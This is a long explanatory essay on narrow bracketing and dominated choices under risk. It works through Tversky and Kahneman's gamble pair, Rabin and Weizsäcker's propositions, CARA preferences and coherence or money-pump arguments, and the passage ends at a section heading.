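# Narrow bracketing: how separate, defensible choices add up to a dominated result

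## How separate choices can combine badly

Narrow bracketing is the habit of making each of several choices separately, ignoring what the others contribute to the total. Behavioural economists named the habit in the 1990s. They study it because choices that each look sensible can add up to a result that the same person would immediately reject. Gambles provide the clearest examples, but the same pattern occurs wherever small decisions accumulate, as they do in savings, health and careers.

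### A pair of decisions

The standard example comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), who asked students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* to imagine winning or losing several hundred dollars. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), the economists Rabin and Weizsäcker used smaller sums in a different currency so that they could run the problem with real money. Their participants saw two decisions on the same sheet and were told to examine both before choosing, and that the gains and losses from both would count towards their pay.

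The first decision is between:

- A: a sure gain of £2.40
- B: a 25% chance of gaining £10 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing

The second is between:

- C: a sure loss of £7.50
- D: a 75% chance of losing £10 and a 25% chance of losing nothing

A and D are both easy to defend. B is worth £2.50 on average, so choosing A gives up ten pence on average in return for certainty. D loses £7.50 on average, the same as C, but leaves a chance of losing nothing. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this pair of preferences to a common tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Their prospect theory describes this tendency with a value curve that flattens as gains or losses grow, so losing £7.50 feels more than three quarters as bad as losing £10.

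However, the chooser's pay depends on the sum of the two results. Since the draws for B and D are independent, the four possible combinations are as follows.

| Combination | Possible totals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | −£5.10 for certain | −£5.10 |
| A with D | 25%: +£2.40; 75%: −£7.60 | −£5.10 |
| B with C | 25%: +£2.50; 75%: −£7.50 | −£5.00 |
| B with D | 6.25%: +£10; 37.5%: £0; 56.25%: −£10 | −£5.00 |

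B with C has the same odds as A with D and pays ten pence more in both outcomes. Yet 73% of respondents chose A with D in the original hypothetical version, and 28% did in the small real-money version. When Tversky and Kahneman switched to joint presentation, which shows the combined results of all the decisions as one menu, nobody chose A with D.

D is B with £10 taken off every payoff, so the two carry the same risk. Someone who chooses A and D pays ten pence to avoid that risk in the first decision, then accepts an identical one in the second without compensation. Choosing B and C would leave her with the same risk and ten pence more.

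### What a bracket is

A bracket is the set of decisions that a chooser evaluates together. Someone who chooses A, and then chooses between C and D without considering the first choice, has two brackets with one decision in each. Narrow bracketing means applying one's preferences to each decision separately. Broad bracketing means applying them to the combined results, which here means choosing a row from the table. The preferences may be the same in both cases.

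Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, put this formally. Let X be the option taken from one menu, Y the option taken from another, and U the chooser's value for a total. A broad bracketer picks the pair that maximizes U(X + Y). A narrow bracketer picks each option as if the other were zero. An observer can test for either kind of bracketing from choices alone. A broad bracketer ends with the same total whenever the available totals are the same, however the experimenter divides them between menus. A narrow bracketer makes the same choice from one menu whatever the other menu contains, so a narrow bracketer who takes A when the other menu offers C and D would also take A if a gift of £1,000 or a large debt replaced that menu.

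Narrow and broad bracketing do not always lead to different choices. A risk-neutral person, who ranks gambles by their averages alone, prefers B to A in isolation and does not mind whether she gets C or D. She ends up at −£5.00 on average, the best figure in the table, without adding the gambles together. Fallucchi and Kaufmann show that narrow and broad bracketing agree across all possible menus only if values are additive, meaning that U(X + Y) always equals U(X) + U(Y). In their example, a worker who will always do one more task for a dollar, and never for less, can ignore how many tasks she has already taken on. But a worker who gets tired has to consider that number, because the sixteenth task takes more effort than the first.

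### Dominated and merely suboptimal results

Calling one gamble worse than another normally requires some knowledge of the person choosing. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assigns a number (a utility) to each outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability and ranks gambles by the sum. Two people with different utilities can rank the same gambles differently, and neither need be wrong. With A and D the usual caution is unnecessary. For any utility function u on which more money is better,

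0.25 u(2.50) + 0.75 u(−7.50) > 0.25 u(2.40) + 0.75 u(−7.60),

because each term on the left is larger than the matching term on the right.

This is a case of first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every amount, and a higher chance for some amount. The chance of finishing above −£7.55 is 100% with B and C but only 25% with A and D. The chance of finishing above £2.45 is 25% with B and C and zero with A and D. The chance of finishing above break-even is 25% with either pair, and there is no amount that A and D are more likely to exceed.

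B with C stochastically dominates A with D because it offers better odds before the draws. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman define plain dominance more strictly, as being better in one state of the world and at least as good in all the others. B with C does not meet that test, because a chooser who takes A with D may escape the loss in D when B would have paid nothing. She then finishes £2.40 up, where B with C would have left her £7.50 down. The probability of this is three in sixteen, but a lucky result does not make A with D the better choice.

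A combination of choices is dominated if another available combination has a better joint result by a standard the chooser cannot reject, such as more money at every probability level. Rabin and Weizsäcker know of no theory of utility that would favour A with D once the chooser looks at combined results. Even theories that allow some violations of dominance, such as those that give weight to disappointment, rule this one out, because the alternative is the same gamble plus a sure sum of money. People who work through the problem also seem to accept the standard. Tversky and Kahneman report that respondents are very surprised to learn that two preferences they thought quite reasonable led them to a dominated combination.

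A with C loses £5.10 for certain, ten pence more than B with C loses on average, so a risk-neutral person would prefer B with C. But a cautious person might well prefer the certain loss to a 75% chance of losing £7.50. A with C is therefore suboptimal for someone who is risk-neutral, but not under every reasonable utility function. An observer can't tell whether someone who picks A and C has made a mistake, whereas picking A and D is clearly a mistake. Rabin and Weizsäcker concentrate on dominated choices for this reason, but add that narrow bracketers will typically lose some utility even when they avoid them.

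### The price of risk

Two more terms help explain why the trap works. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, or roughly what she would give up on average to avoid the risk.

Someone who takes A over B values B at £2.40 or less. B's expected value is £2.50, so her risk premium for it is at least 10 pence. If she also takes D over C, she values D at no less than its expected value of −£7.50, so her risk premium for D is zero or negative. Suppose she values B at £2.20 and D at −£7.00. Her risk premium is then 30 pence for B and −50 pence for D, although the only difference between the gambles is that D's outcomes are each £10 lower.

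She chooses A and D because her attitude to risk changes when a fixed sum is added to every payoff. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), that attitude stays the same, so a person has the same premium for B and D. Choosing A requires a premium of at least ten pence, and choosing D requires one of no more than zero, so a person with CARA preferences never chooses both. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that for nearly everyone else, there is some pair of decisions with this structure in which separate choices combine into a dominated result.

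### A loss that nobody need collect

The money pump is a better-known story among economists and philosophers about preferences that cost a person money. Suppose she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A trader offers her a series of swaps, each for a small fee and each to something she prefers, until she holds what she started with and the trader has her fees. The scheme requires someone who knows her preferences and arranges the offers accordingly.

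Narrow bracketing can cause a loss even when no one else designs the offers or profits from them. Experimenters designed this pair, but similar choices can arise without them. Suppose a smallholder can harvest early for a sure £240 or wait for a 25% chance of a £1,000 crop. She also has an old boiler, which she can replace for £750 or leave alone with a 75% chance of a £1,000 breakdown. If she harvests early and leaves the boiler, she has made the A and D choices at a hundred times the stakes. She is £10 worse off at the same odds than if she had waited and replaced the boiler, and no one else gains that £10.

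A narrow bracketer can therefore make a dominated choice overall even if she avoids exploitative traders and isn't especially unlucky in the decisions she faces. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that with a large and varied set of decisions, just one pair with the wrong structure makes her overall choice dominated. Their theory doesn't establish how common such pairs are outside the laboratory.

### Concurrent and sequential decisions

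Tversky and Kahneman described their two decisions as concurrent. Respondents could read both before choosing in either, and B with C was available throughout. Many decisions are sequential, and people can no longer change their earlier choices when they face later ones.

The difference affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose she chooses between A and B on Monday and between C and D on Tuesday, and her choice of A is irrevocable. On Tuesday only two rows of the table remain. Even a broad bracketer must then choose between a sure loss of £5.10 and a gamble with the same average and a 25% chance of ending £2.40 ahead. Neither dominates the other, and she may reasonably prefer the gamble. If she takes it, her final position is dominated by B with C, which she gave up on Monday. If she knew on Monday what Tuesday would bring, she could have compared all four totals. If she did not know, it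 is much harder to say that she made a mistake.

Sequence also affects how people bracket choices. Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz (2021), in *Choice bracketing and experience-based choice*, argue that people naturally bracket narrowly when they choose repeatedly and see the result each time, as commuters do when they pick a route every morning. They also describe an experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky with a gamble that offers even chances of winning $2,000 and losing $500. Most people preferred six plays to five, yet most turned down a sixth play when told they had already played five times and the results were still unknown, though only the bracketing of the sixth play had changed.

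### The origin of the term

Tversky and Kahneman described the idea in 1981, before it was called "choice bracketing". They proposed that people generally evaluate an act in a "minimal account", which includes its direct consequences but leaves out other assets and the results of earlier gambles. Itamar Simonson later found that 64% of people who chose three days' snacks in advance picked three different ones, compared with 9% of people who chose on each day. In *Diversification Bias* (1995), Read and Loewenstein offered "choice bracketing" as one explanation. They suggested that people treat choices presented together as a portfolio and seek variety, but tend to pick their favourite when making a single choice.

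Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, made the phrase a general term and contrasted narrow with broad bracketing. They concluded from research on many kinds of decisions that broad bracketing generally leads to higher utility and that people often fail to do it when they could. They did not claim that it is always better. In the snack experiments, for example, people who planned ahead seem to have chosen more variety than they would later want.

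People agree on the arithmetic of the ten pence but hold at least four views of what has gone wrong. Many behavioural economists call narrow bracketing an error, and Fallucchi and Kaufmann point out that people do it even when bracketing broadly only requires adding 15 to 15. Some coherence theorists, who judge preferences by how well they fit together, see a dominated result as a sign that the preferences themselves are defective. Their critics blame a failure of planning, and hold that a good planner can avoid such results even with preferential gaps, where someone prefers neither of two options and still prefers neither after one is slightly improved. Theorists of bounded rationality accept the occasional dominated result as a consequence of limited computation, since the most extreme broad bracketing means considering every choice in life together, which an interview from Simon Fraser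 University (2024) describes as really hard to do.

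## The view that narrow bracketing is an error

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a narrow bracketer with almost any attitude to risk will choose a dominated combination, like A with D, in some pair of independent decisions, so the problem is not limited to prospect theory. Their theorem is the best reason for calling narrow bracketing an error, because it assumes very little about the person beyond a preference for more money over less.

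### The model

A person faces several menus at once. Every option is a gamble over changes in her wealth, the gambles on different menus are independent, and she ends up with the sum of the results. A narrow bracketer applies the same ranking of gambles to each menu separately.

Rabin and Weizsäcker assume that the decision maker can compare any two gambles, always prefers a gamble to any other that it stochastically dominates, and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble. She may like or dislike risk, and she need not maximize expected utility. Because she always prefers a dominating gamble, she never makes a dominated choice from a single menu, so a dominated overall result must come from the way her choices combine.

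The model also includes a measure of how large the mistake is. One gamble dominates another by an amount d if everyone who prefers more money would find the first at least as good as the second plus a sure payment of d. B with C dominates A with D by ten pence.

### Proposition 1: a changing risk premium is enough

Adding a fixed sum c to every payoff of any gamble L gives the shifted gamble L + c. By Proposition 1, if the chooser's risk premiums for L and L + c differ by more than d, there is a pair of independent two-option decisions in which she picks a combination dominated by an amount d.

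The proof constructs the pair. Let m be the average payoff of L, P her premium for L, and Q her premium for L + c. Suppose Q is the larger, so that Q − P > d. (If P is larger, the same argument works with the gambles swapped.) Her certainty equivalents are then m − P for L and m + c − Q for L + c. Now offer her these decisions, where e is a small sum:

- Decision 1: the gamble L + c, or a sure m + c − Q + e
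- Decision 2: the gamble L, or a sure m − P − e

In decision 1 the sure amount is e more than the gamble is worth to her, so she takes it. In decision 2 the sure amount is e less than the gamble is worth to her, so she takes the gamble. Her total is

L + (m + c − Q + e).

The opposite choices would have given her

(L + c) + (m − P − e).

Both totals are L plus a fixed sum. The fixed sum for the opposite choices is larger by Q − P − 2e, so they pay that much more at every level of luck. Because Q − P is greater than d, this difference is at least d when e is small enough, which completes the proof.

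By playing safe in decision 1, she gives up Q − e on average, which is more than the P + e she would have given up by playing safe in decision 2.

The proof holds whether P and Q are positive or negative. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, one is positive and the other is negative, but a person who dislikes risk at every level of payoff can also choose a dominated combination if she dislikes it more at some levels than at others.

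### An example with logarithmic utility

Suppose she has £100 and her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth. Logarithmic utility is a standard way to represent someone who is always cautious, but less so as she gets richer. Her certainty equivalent for an even chance of two wealth levels is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. She faces two decisions:

- Decision 1: a sure loss of £13, or an even chance of losing £50 or gaining £50
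- Decision 2: a sure gain of £93, or an even chance of gaining £50 or gaining £150

The gamble in decision 1 would leave her with £50 or £150. The geometric mean is £86.60, so she values the gamble at a loss of £13.40 and prefers to lose £13 for certain. The gamble in decision 2 would leave her with £150 or £250. The geometric mean is £193.65, so she values this gamble at a gain of £93.65 and prefers it to a sure gain of £93.

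Together, her choices give her an even chance of gaining £37 or £137. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of gaining £43 or £143, which is £6 better whichever way the coin falls. Her premiums for the two gambles are £13.40 and £6.35. They differ by about £7.05, which is the most that this pair of gambles could cost her. She loses only £6 because the sure amounts are rounded.

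A broad bracketer with the same logarithmic utility would have compared the four totals:

| Combination | Change in wealth | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Lose £13, gain £93 | +£80 for certain | +£80.00 |
| Lose £13, gamble in decision 2 | 50%: +£37; 50%: +£137 | +£80.19 |
| Gamble in decision 1, gain £93 | 50%: +£43; 50%: +£143 | +£86.41 |
| Gamble in both | 25%: £0; 50%: +£100; 25%: +£200 | +£86.12 |

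She would have gambled in decision 1 and taken the sure £93. This supports the view that the bracketing is the error, because she recovers the £6 by keeping the same attitude to risk and applying it to totals.

The woman in the example maximizes expected utility in each separate choice, using the same utility function every time, but this consistency helps her little. Rabin and Weizsäcker, following the decision theorist Peter Wakker, conclude that a person can satisfy the axioms of expected utility in each choice and still lack the rationality that people associate with the theory.

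### How large the loss can be

Proposition 1 applies to any change in the premium, however small, so the loss it guarantees might be trivial. Proposition 2 gives a figure for people who maximize the expected value of a smooth utility function v. The figure measures how far v is from the nearest CARA function, for which the premium would never change.

K is a sum of money that measures how far a person's utility curve is from the closest CARA curve. With money on the horizontal axis, the distance between two curves is the largest horizontal gap between them, and the closest CARA curve is the one that makes this gap as small as possible. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that some pair of independent decisions, with payoffs only from the range over which K was measured, will cost a narrow bracketer almost K or more.

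Their proof uses the CARA curve nearest to v. This curve must reach its maximum distance from v at four or more points, on alternating sides of v, because otherwise a small shift or bend would bring it closer. They use these points to build a gamble and then move it along the range. Its premium under v changes by at least K, while its premium under the CARA curve stays fixed. By Proposition 1, that change leads to a dominated choice.

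For the logarithmic chooser, with payoffs between −£50 and +£150, K is about £2.40. The pair above already costs her £6, so the bound is cautious. K grows as the range of payoffs widens, and without limit for most of the utility functions that economists use. Rabin and Weizsäcker add that narrow bracketing becomes less plausible as the stakes rise, so people are least likely to incur the very large losses.

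### Slightly narrow brackets

A natural reply is that few people ignore their other decisions completely. Proposition 3 deals with people who ignore them only in part. It uses a formula from work in finance by Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler, in which a person chooses the combination that maximizes

g × E[u(total)] + (1 − g) × (the sum of E[u(result)] over the separate decisions),

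where E stands for the expected value. The weight g is zero for a fully narrow bracketer and would be one for a fully broad bracketer. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that unless u belongs to the CARA family, any g below one leaves some pair of independent decisions in which she makes a dominated choice. Someone who puts 99% of the weight on totals is still exposed.

The proof begins with two sure payoffs at which u has different degrees of risk aversion, and offers a small even gamble around each. Both gambles add the same small risk to the same total, so they differ only in the narrow part of the formula. This difference makes her demand more compensation for one gamble than for the other. If she is offered a sum between these two amounts, she refuses one gamble and accepts a slightly worse copy of it. The proposition gives no minimum loss, and because its proof uses very small gambles, someone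 who is almost a broad bracketer may lose very little.

Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, leaves out the formula on the grounds that people bracket narrowly to make evaluation simpler, whereas averaging a broad and a narrow valuation is more work than doing either. He also cites an experiment in which the formula best described only about 5% of subjects. Adding up utilities from separate decisions creates another problem, which Ke and Zhang (2026) illustrate in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* with an example that involves no risk. If each extra pound is worth less than the last, the sum of utilities is higher for £1 from each of two sources than for £2 from one, though the total is the same. They avoid this by adding certainty equivalents, which are amounts of money, instead of utilities.

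### Who is safe

The converse of the propositions also holds: a person with CARA preferences never makes a dominated combination of choices from independent menus. Her utility for a total x can be written as −exp(−rx), where r measures her aversion to risk. (For someone who seeks risk, r is negative and the sign in front changes.) The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. Her certainty equivalents therefore add up:

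CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y).

When she picks the option with the highest certainty equivalent from each menu, she also gets the highest certainty equivalent for the total. This is the same result she would get by bracketing broadly, and a broad bracketer who prefers more money never picks a dominated total.

Few economists think this describes most people. Laboratory evidence suggests that aversion to a given risk falls as payoffs rise, as it does with logarithmic utility. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out, however, that most such estimates leave out the subjects' income from outside the experiment and so assume narrow bracketing from the start.

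Someone who maximizes expected value is better protected against dominated results. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the gambles are independent. So if they take the option with the highest expected value from each menu, no other combination has a higher expected total. A dominating gamble always has a higher expected value than the gamble it dominates, so no available combination can dominate theirs. This depends on payoffs that add, as sums of money do. The values of a left shoe and a right shoe from different sellers don't add, because each is worth almost nothing alone, and a buyer who values them separately will go without a good pair.

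The same protection applies in games, where the uncertainty comes from other players. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who plays poker and rock-paper-scissors on the same evening and collects the sum of her winnings. In a Nash equilibrium, each player maximizes her expected payoff given what the others do. If everyone plays an equilibrium of each game separately, the result is also an equilibrium of the two games combined. The paper describes bracketing in such separable settings as consistent with rationality.

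Rabin and Weizsäcker left open which other attitudes to risk are safe once expected utility is set aside. A premium that stays constant when a fixed sum is added is not enough. Consider someone who ranks gambles by their median, the middle outcome. Adding £100 to every payoff adds £100 to the median, so her premium does not change and the construction in Proposition 1 cannot catch her. But suppose she faces these decisions:

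- Decision 1: a sure £1, or a 51% chance of nothing and a 49% chance of £20
- Decision 2: a 49% chance of nothing and a 51% chance of £10, or a 51% chance of £9 and a 49% chance of £20

She takes the sure £1 because the median of the alternative is zero. In decision 2 she takes the gamble with a median of £10 over the one with a median of £9. Her total is £1 or £11. The opposite choices pay at least £9, with a 74% chance of £20 or more, so they dominate hers by a wide margin.

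*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a narrow bracketer avoids dominated combinations of independent gambles if and only if her certainty equivalent for each gamble is a weighted average of the certainty equivalents that CARA choosers would give it, with the same weights for every gamble. The average may include the limiting cases, which are the gamble's expected value, its worst outcome and its best. A person might give half the weight to a cautious CARA valuation and half to a risk-seeking one. She would not be an expected utility maximizer, and she could be cautious about some gambles and risk-seeking about others, but her certainty equivalent for a combination of independent gambles would still equal the sum of her certainty equivalents for each.

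This result slightly widens the exception that Rabin and Weizsäcker found. It also assumes that a gamble's payoffs are limited, or at least that extreme ones are very rare. Mu and colleagues note that when gambles can have thicker tails than this, some CARA certainty equivalents become infinite, and expected value is the only rule left that respects dominance and adds up across independent gambles.

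### Correlated gambles

So far the gambles in different decisions have been independent. If they can be correlated, CARA preferences no longer protect a narrow bracketer. Suppose she values an even chance of £100 at £44. She holds one ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads and another that pays £100 if the same coin lands tails, and she can sell each for £45. Each sale looks like a good deal on its own, so she sells both and has £90, when keeping both would have given her £100 for certain. Someone who likes risk makes the opposite mistake. If she values each ticket at £56 and can sell it for £55, she keeps both and has £100 instead of £110.

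The example is a version of a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate for bracketing a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about when such sets exist. If a narrow bracketer is not risk-neutral, some series of choices between correlated gambles leads her to a dominated result. Only expected values add up for every pair of gambles, correlated or not, so only a narrow bracketer who maximizes expected value is sure to avoid dominated results.

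Rabin and Weizsäcker regard their own result as the more striking one. It is not very surprising that a person gets into trouble by overlooking that one ticket pays exactly when another does not. But most of the risks in a person's life have little to do with one another, and ignoring a decision with an unrelated outcome seems much more innocent.

Narrow bracketing also differs from correlation neglect, as Zhang explains. Someone who neglects correlation adds up her results but treats them as independent. She too would sell both tickets, because she would imagine a chance of losing on both. But she would avoid choosing A with D, because those gambles really are independent.

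Ke and Zhang extend the analysis to brackets of any size. In their model, a person sorts several sources of income into brackets. She might put her salary and investments in one bracket and rent in another. She adds up the income within each bracket, finds the certainty equivalent of each subtotal, and then adds the certainty equivalents.

They show that when sources can be correlated, a person respects dominance in every choice only if her preferences match those of an expected utility maximizer with a single bracket. Dominance therefore rules out any bracketing that changes her preferences, however broad the brackets are. Someone who maximizes expected value is no exception, because she ranks totals the same way whether she has one bracket or ten.

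When the sources are independent, a person who brackets them separately can still respect dominance, but only if she applies the same CARA function in every bracket. If she is more cautious with her pension than with her other savings, she will pay too much for safety in the pension, even if her absolute risk aversion is constant within each.

Broader brackets help a person avoid dominated choices. Ke and Zhang prove that she respects dominance over a group of income sources, with the rest held at zero, exactly when the whole group fits inside one of her brackets. (For this result they describe her by the broadest brackets that fit her preferences.) Merging brackets can therefore only add to the choices in which she is safe. If she brackets salary with investments, she is safe when only those two are at stake, but not when rent is also at stake. Someone who brackets investments with rent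 is safe when only those two are at stake, and neither person is safer overall.

### Whether the error has an excuse

One possible defence of dominated choices comes from a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Rabin himself. In that theory, people care about money partly as news about what they can consume later, so a small loss today can hurt even if it hardly affects lifetime wealth. If the results of several gambles arrive at different times, such a person may have good reason to consider each gamble by itself.

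This would excuse some behaviour that economists had classed as narrow bracketing. But it cannot excuse choosing A with D when the results arrive together, because she then gets one piece of news about one total. Another defence is that adding up takes effort, but this is hard to apply to two simple decisions on the same sheet of paper. It is stronger when there are many decisions.

### What the theorem leaves open

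The propositions show that harmful pairs exist, but not that they are common or costly. Rabin and Weizsäcker also leave open whether businesses would want or be able to arrange them.

Dominated pairs can exist without being common, and the logarithmic example gives some idea of the difference. With those two gambles, her result is dominated only if she will accept the sure amount in decision 1 (more than −£13.40), will refuse the sure amount in decision 2 (less than £93.65), and the two amounts differ by more than £100. If each sure amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between the best and worst payoffs of the gamble beside it, all three conditions hold in about one in 400 pairs. But twenty decisions of each kind contain 400 pairs, so she could expect about one dominated pair among them, which is enough to make her overall result dominated. Real decisions do not come in such neatly matched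 sets, so this calculation doesn't show how often dominated pairs occur in practice.

The number of dominated choices is also a poor guide to the harm. If the sure gain in the example's decision 2 were £86 instead of £93, she would still take the sure loss of £13 and the gamble in decision 2, but no other combination would dominate hers. By her own logarithmic utility, gambling in both decisions would be worth £86.12 to her, while her combination is worth £80.19. This loss of £5.93 is almost as large as the £6.22 she lost when her result was dominated.

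## The view that a dominated result reveals incoherent preferences

The logarithmic chooser recovers her £6 by adding up her results, without changing her attitude to risk. Coherence theorists instead judge her by whether any single set of preferences fits all her choices. If none does, they argue, she is liable to end up with less than she could have had by her own standards, and that loss reveals that her preferences are incoherent.

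In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent must be following a "dominated strategy" if its choices don't fit any consistent utilities and probabilities. A strategy is dominated when another available strategy does strictly better. He applies this argument to human decisions and to how an advanced AI would look to outside observers. He calls his examples intuitive arguments rather than proofs.

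The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends a more exact version. He argues that rational preferences satisfy four axioms, which together imply expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent, so she has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
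- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

For every axiom except continuity, Gustafsson constructs a series of offers that leads anyone who violates the axiom to pay for something she could have kept for free. His argument for continuity is almost of this kind.

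### One price for a life

Yudkowsky's main example, a hospital administrator named Robert, comes from an experiment in which most subjects were angry that Robert would even weigh a child's $1 million liver transplant against the hospital's other needs. But other hospital spending saves lives too, so Yudkowsky supposes that Robert cares only about saving as many people as his budget allows.

Suppose Robert funds a $2 million treatment that saves one life and refuses a $500,000 treatment that also saves one. If he swapped them, he would save as many people and have $1.5 million left, enough to save three more if his list included three more $500,000 treatments. No single limit on what he would pay per life is consistent with both choices.

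Now suppose he sets a price of $1 million per life. He funds every treatment that costs less than this per life and refuses every treatment that costs more. If he cancels treatments that save ten lives, he frees less than $10 million, but saving ten other people with the treatments he refused would cost more than $10 million. The same holds for any number of lives, so no swap can save as many people for less money.

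The most the hospital will pay to save a life has to be the same in every ward. If the heart ward pays up to $2 million per life and the children's ward pays up to $400,000, neither ward can improve its own list by swapping, but the hospital can still save more lives or spend less by moving funds from the heart ward to the children's ward.

A single price per life also makes narrow bracketing harmless. Robert can score each treatment by multiplying the lives it saves by the price and subtracting its cost. A list's total is the sum of its treatments' scores, so funding every treatment with a positive score gives the highest possible total.

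Yudkowsky notes an exception for large treatments. Suppose Robert has $4 million left and spends it on a treatment that saves eight people, at $500,000 each. He can't afford a $5 million programme that would save 15, at about $333,000 each. To pay for it, he would have to cancel the $4 million treatment and find another $1 million. If every other $1 million in his budget already saves at least seven people, this would save no additional lives. So refusing a treatment that costs less per life doesn't prove waste unless he could have afforded the swap.

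The argument also doesn't require Robert to have a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000 and is offered none in between, any price in that range is consistent with his choices.

Judging a result to be dominated requires an aim. *Public Policy Toward Life Saving* (1979), a working paper in health economics, shows that saving the most lives can conflict with spending according to what people are willing to pay. A hospital that funds a $2 million treatment because its patients would rather pay for it has not wasted money by its own standard, even if another treatment would save more lives.

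Yudkowsky answers the problem of mixed aims with an example about trading fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with. She is worse off however she values oranges against apples, because she gave four apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for fewer apples each. Similarly, Robert could value a child's life at five times a grandparent's, but if his rate changes between decisions, he could rearrange his spending to save more people of one age and no fewer of the other.

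### From prices to expected utility

Yudkowsky extends the argument to risk by adapting a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

No utility function u fits both preferences. The preference for the certain million requires

u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m) + 0.1 u($0).

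Halving both sides and adding 0.5 u($0) gives

0.5 u($1m) + 0.5 u($0) > 0.45 u($5m) + 0.55 u($0),

which means that she should also prefer the 50% chance of $1 million.

Yudkowsky then shows how someone with these preferences can lose money. She gets nothing if a coin lands heads, and if it lands tails she gets whatever a switch is set to, which is currently the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a cent to set the switch to the 90% chance of $5 million, because she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million overall to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million and pays another cent to switch back, which leaves her two cents worse off than if she had never touched the switch.

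Someone who saw this coming would keep her first cent. Gustafsson therefore designs offers that also make people who look ahead lose money. With Yudkowsky's figures, his argument against violating independence starts with her holding the 45% chance of $5 million, which becomes a 90% chance if the coin lands tails. She knows that after tails someone will offer her $1 million for it, and that she will accept. Unless she prevents that offer, her gamble amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million, which she likes less, so she pays a cent now to prevent it. She ends up with her original gamble, less a cent, when she could have kept it for free by refusing both offers.

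### Standards of "worse"

Robert, Alice and the woman at the switch all do worse than they could have done, but not in the same sense.

| Standard | A result is worse than another if | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse in every state | it pays less however the uncertainty turns out | Paying to flip the switch and flip it back | She prefers more money to less |
| First-order stochastically dominated | it never gives a better chance of exceeding an amount, and sometimes gives a worse one | A with D, when B with C was available | She also cares only about amounts and their probabilities |
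| Worse on the dimensions she values | it gives her less of something she values and no more of anything else | Alice's fruit | She wants more of each thing, at whatever rate of exchange |
| Merely suboptimal | her own utility function ranks it lower | A with C, for a risk-neutral person | She has that utility function |

A lucky draw can leave her better off with A and D than with B and C, so A with D is not worse in every state. Gustafsson relies on a principle that still covers this case, because each outcome of A with D is ten pence worse than an equally likely outcome of B with C. Gustafsson argues that even people who dislike risk should accept this comparison, since the worse gamble is no safer.

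A coherence argument can rest on any standard in the table except mere suboptimality. The argument is supposed to show that a rational person's choices fit a utility function, so starting by scoring her choices with a utility function would be circular.

The argument therefore does not apply to some large losses. When the sure gain in the logarithmic chooser's second decision was £86, she lost £5.93 by her own utility function, but no available combination dominated hers. Someone who insisted on gaining at least £37 but was otherwise indifferent to risk would have picked the same combination from a joint menu, so her choices are consistent with that person's preferences, though not with her own.

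### Availability, knowledge and the whole sequence

Gustafsson's central principle is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. He applies it only if a person knew which decisions she faced and could have carried out the better plan intentionally. She need not be irrational if she loses to someone who knows more than she does. Likewise, Robert has done nothing incoherent if doctors develop the $500,000 treatment after he has spent the $2 million.

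The argument also requires evaluating the whole sequence of choices. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up back home with less money, but she wanted the trip. If she may value any step along the way, any behaviour can be the best way to get what she wants.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) assumes that only the final state has value. Without this assumption, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards on individual steps. The theorem involves no trades, adversaries or uncertainty. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. If it starts in state X, it ends in X, so its policy is optimal only if X is at least as good as every other state. The same is true of every starting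 state, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case nothing the agent does matters.

For A and D, the equivalent assumption is that she cares about her total pay. Someone who enjoys each win for its own sake may have a reason to choose A that the totals leave out.

Gustafsson does not think it is always irrational to miss a sure benefit. Suppose someone offers an agent an endless series of trades that each add to her money, but she must give it all back and pay a penalty if she never stops. Wherever she stops, she would have done better to stop later. Because she prefers more money to less, she is bound to miss a sure gain, yet that preference is not irrational. Gustafsson therefore objects to paying for what one could have had for free, not to forgoing a sure benefit.

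This restriction matters for self-inflicted losses, because a person who chooses A and D has not paid anyone for something she already had. But the endless series is unusual because it has no best stopping point. The person who chose A and D had four combinations to choose from, and she could have chosen one that none of the others dominates. It therefore seems fair to count her dominated result against her, even though Gustafsson's principle does not cover it.

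### From a dominated result to defective preferences

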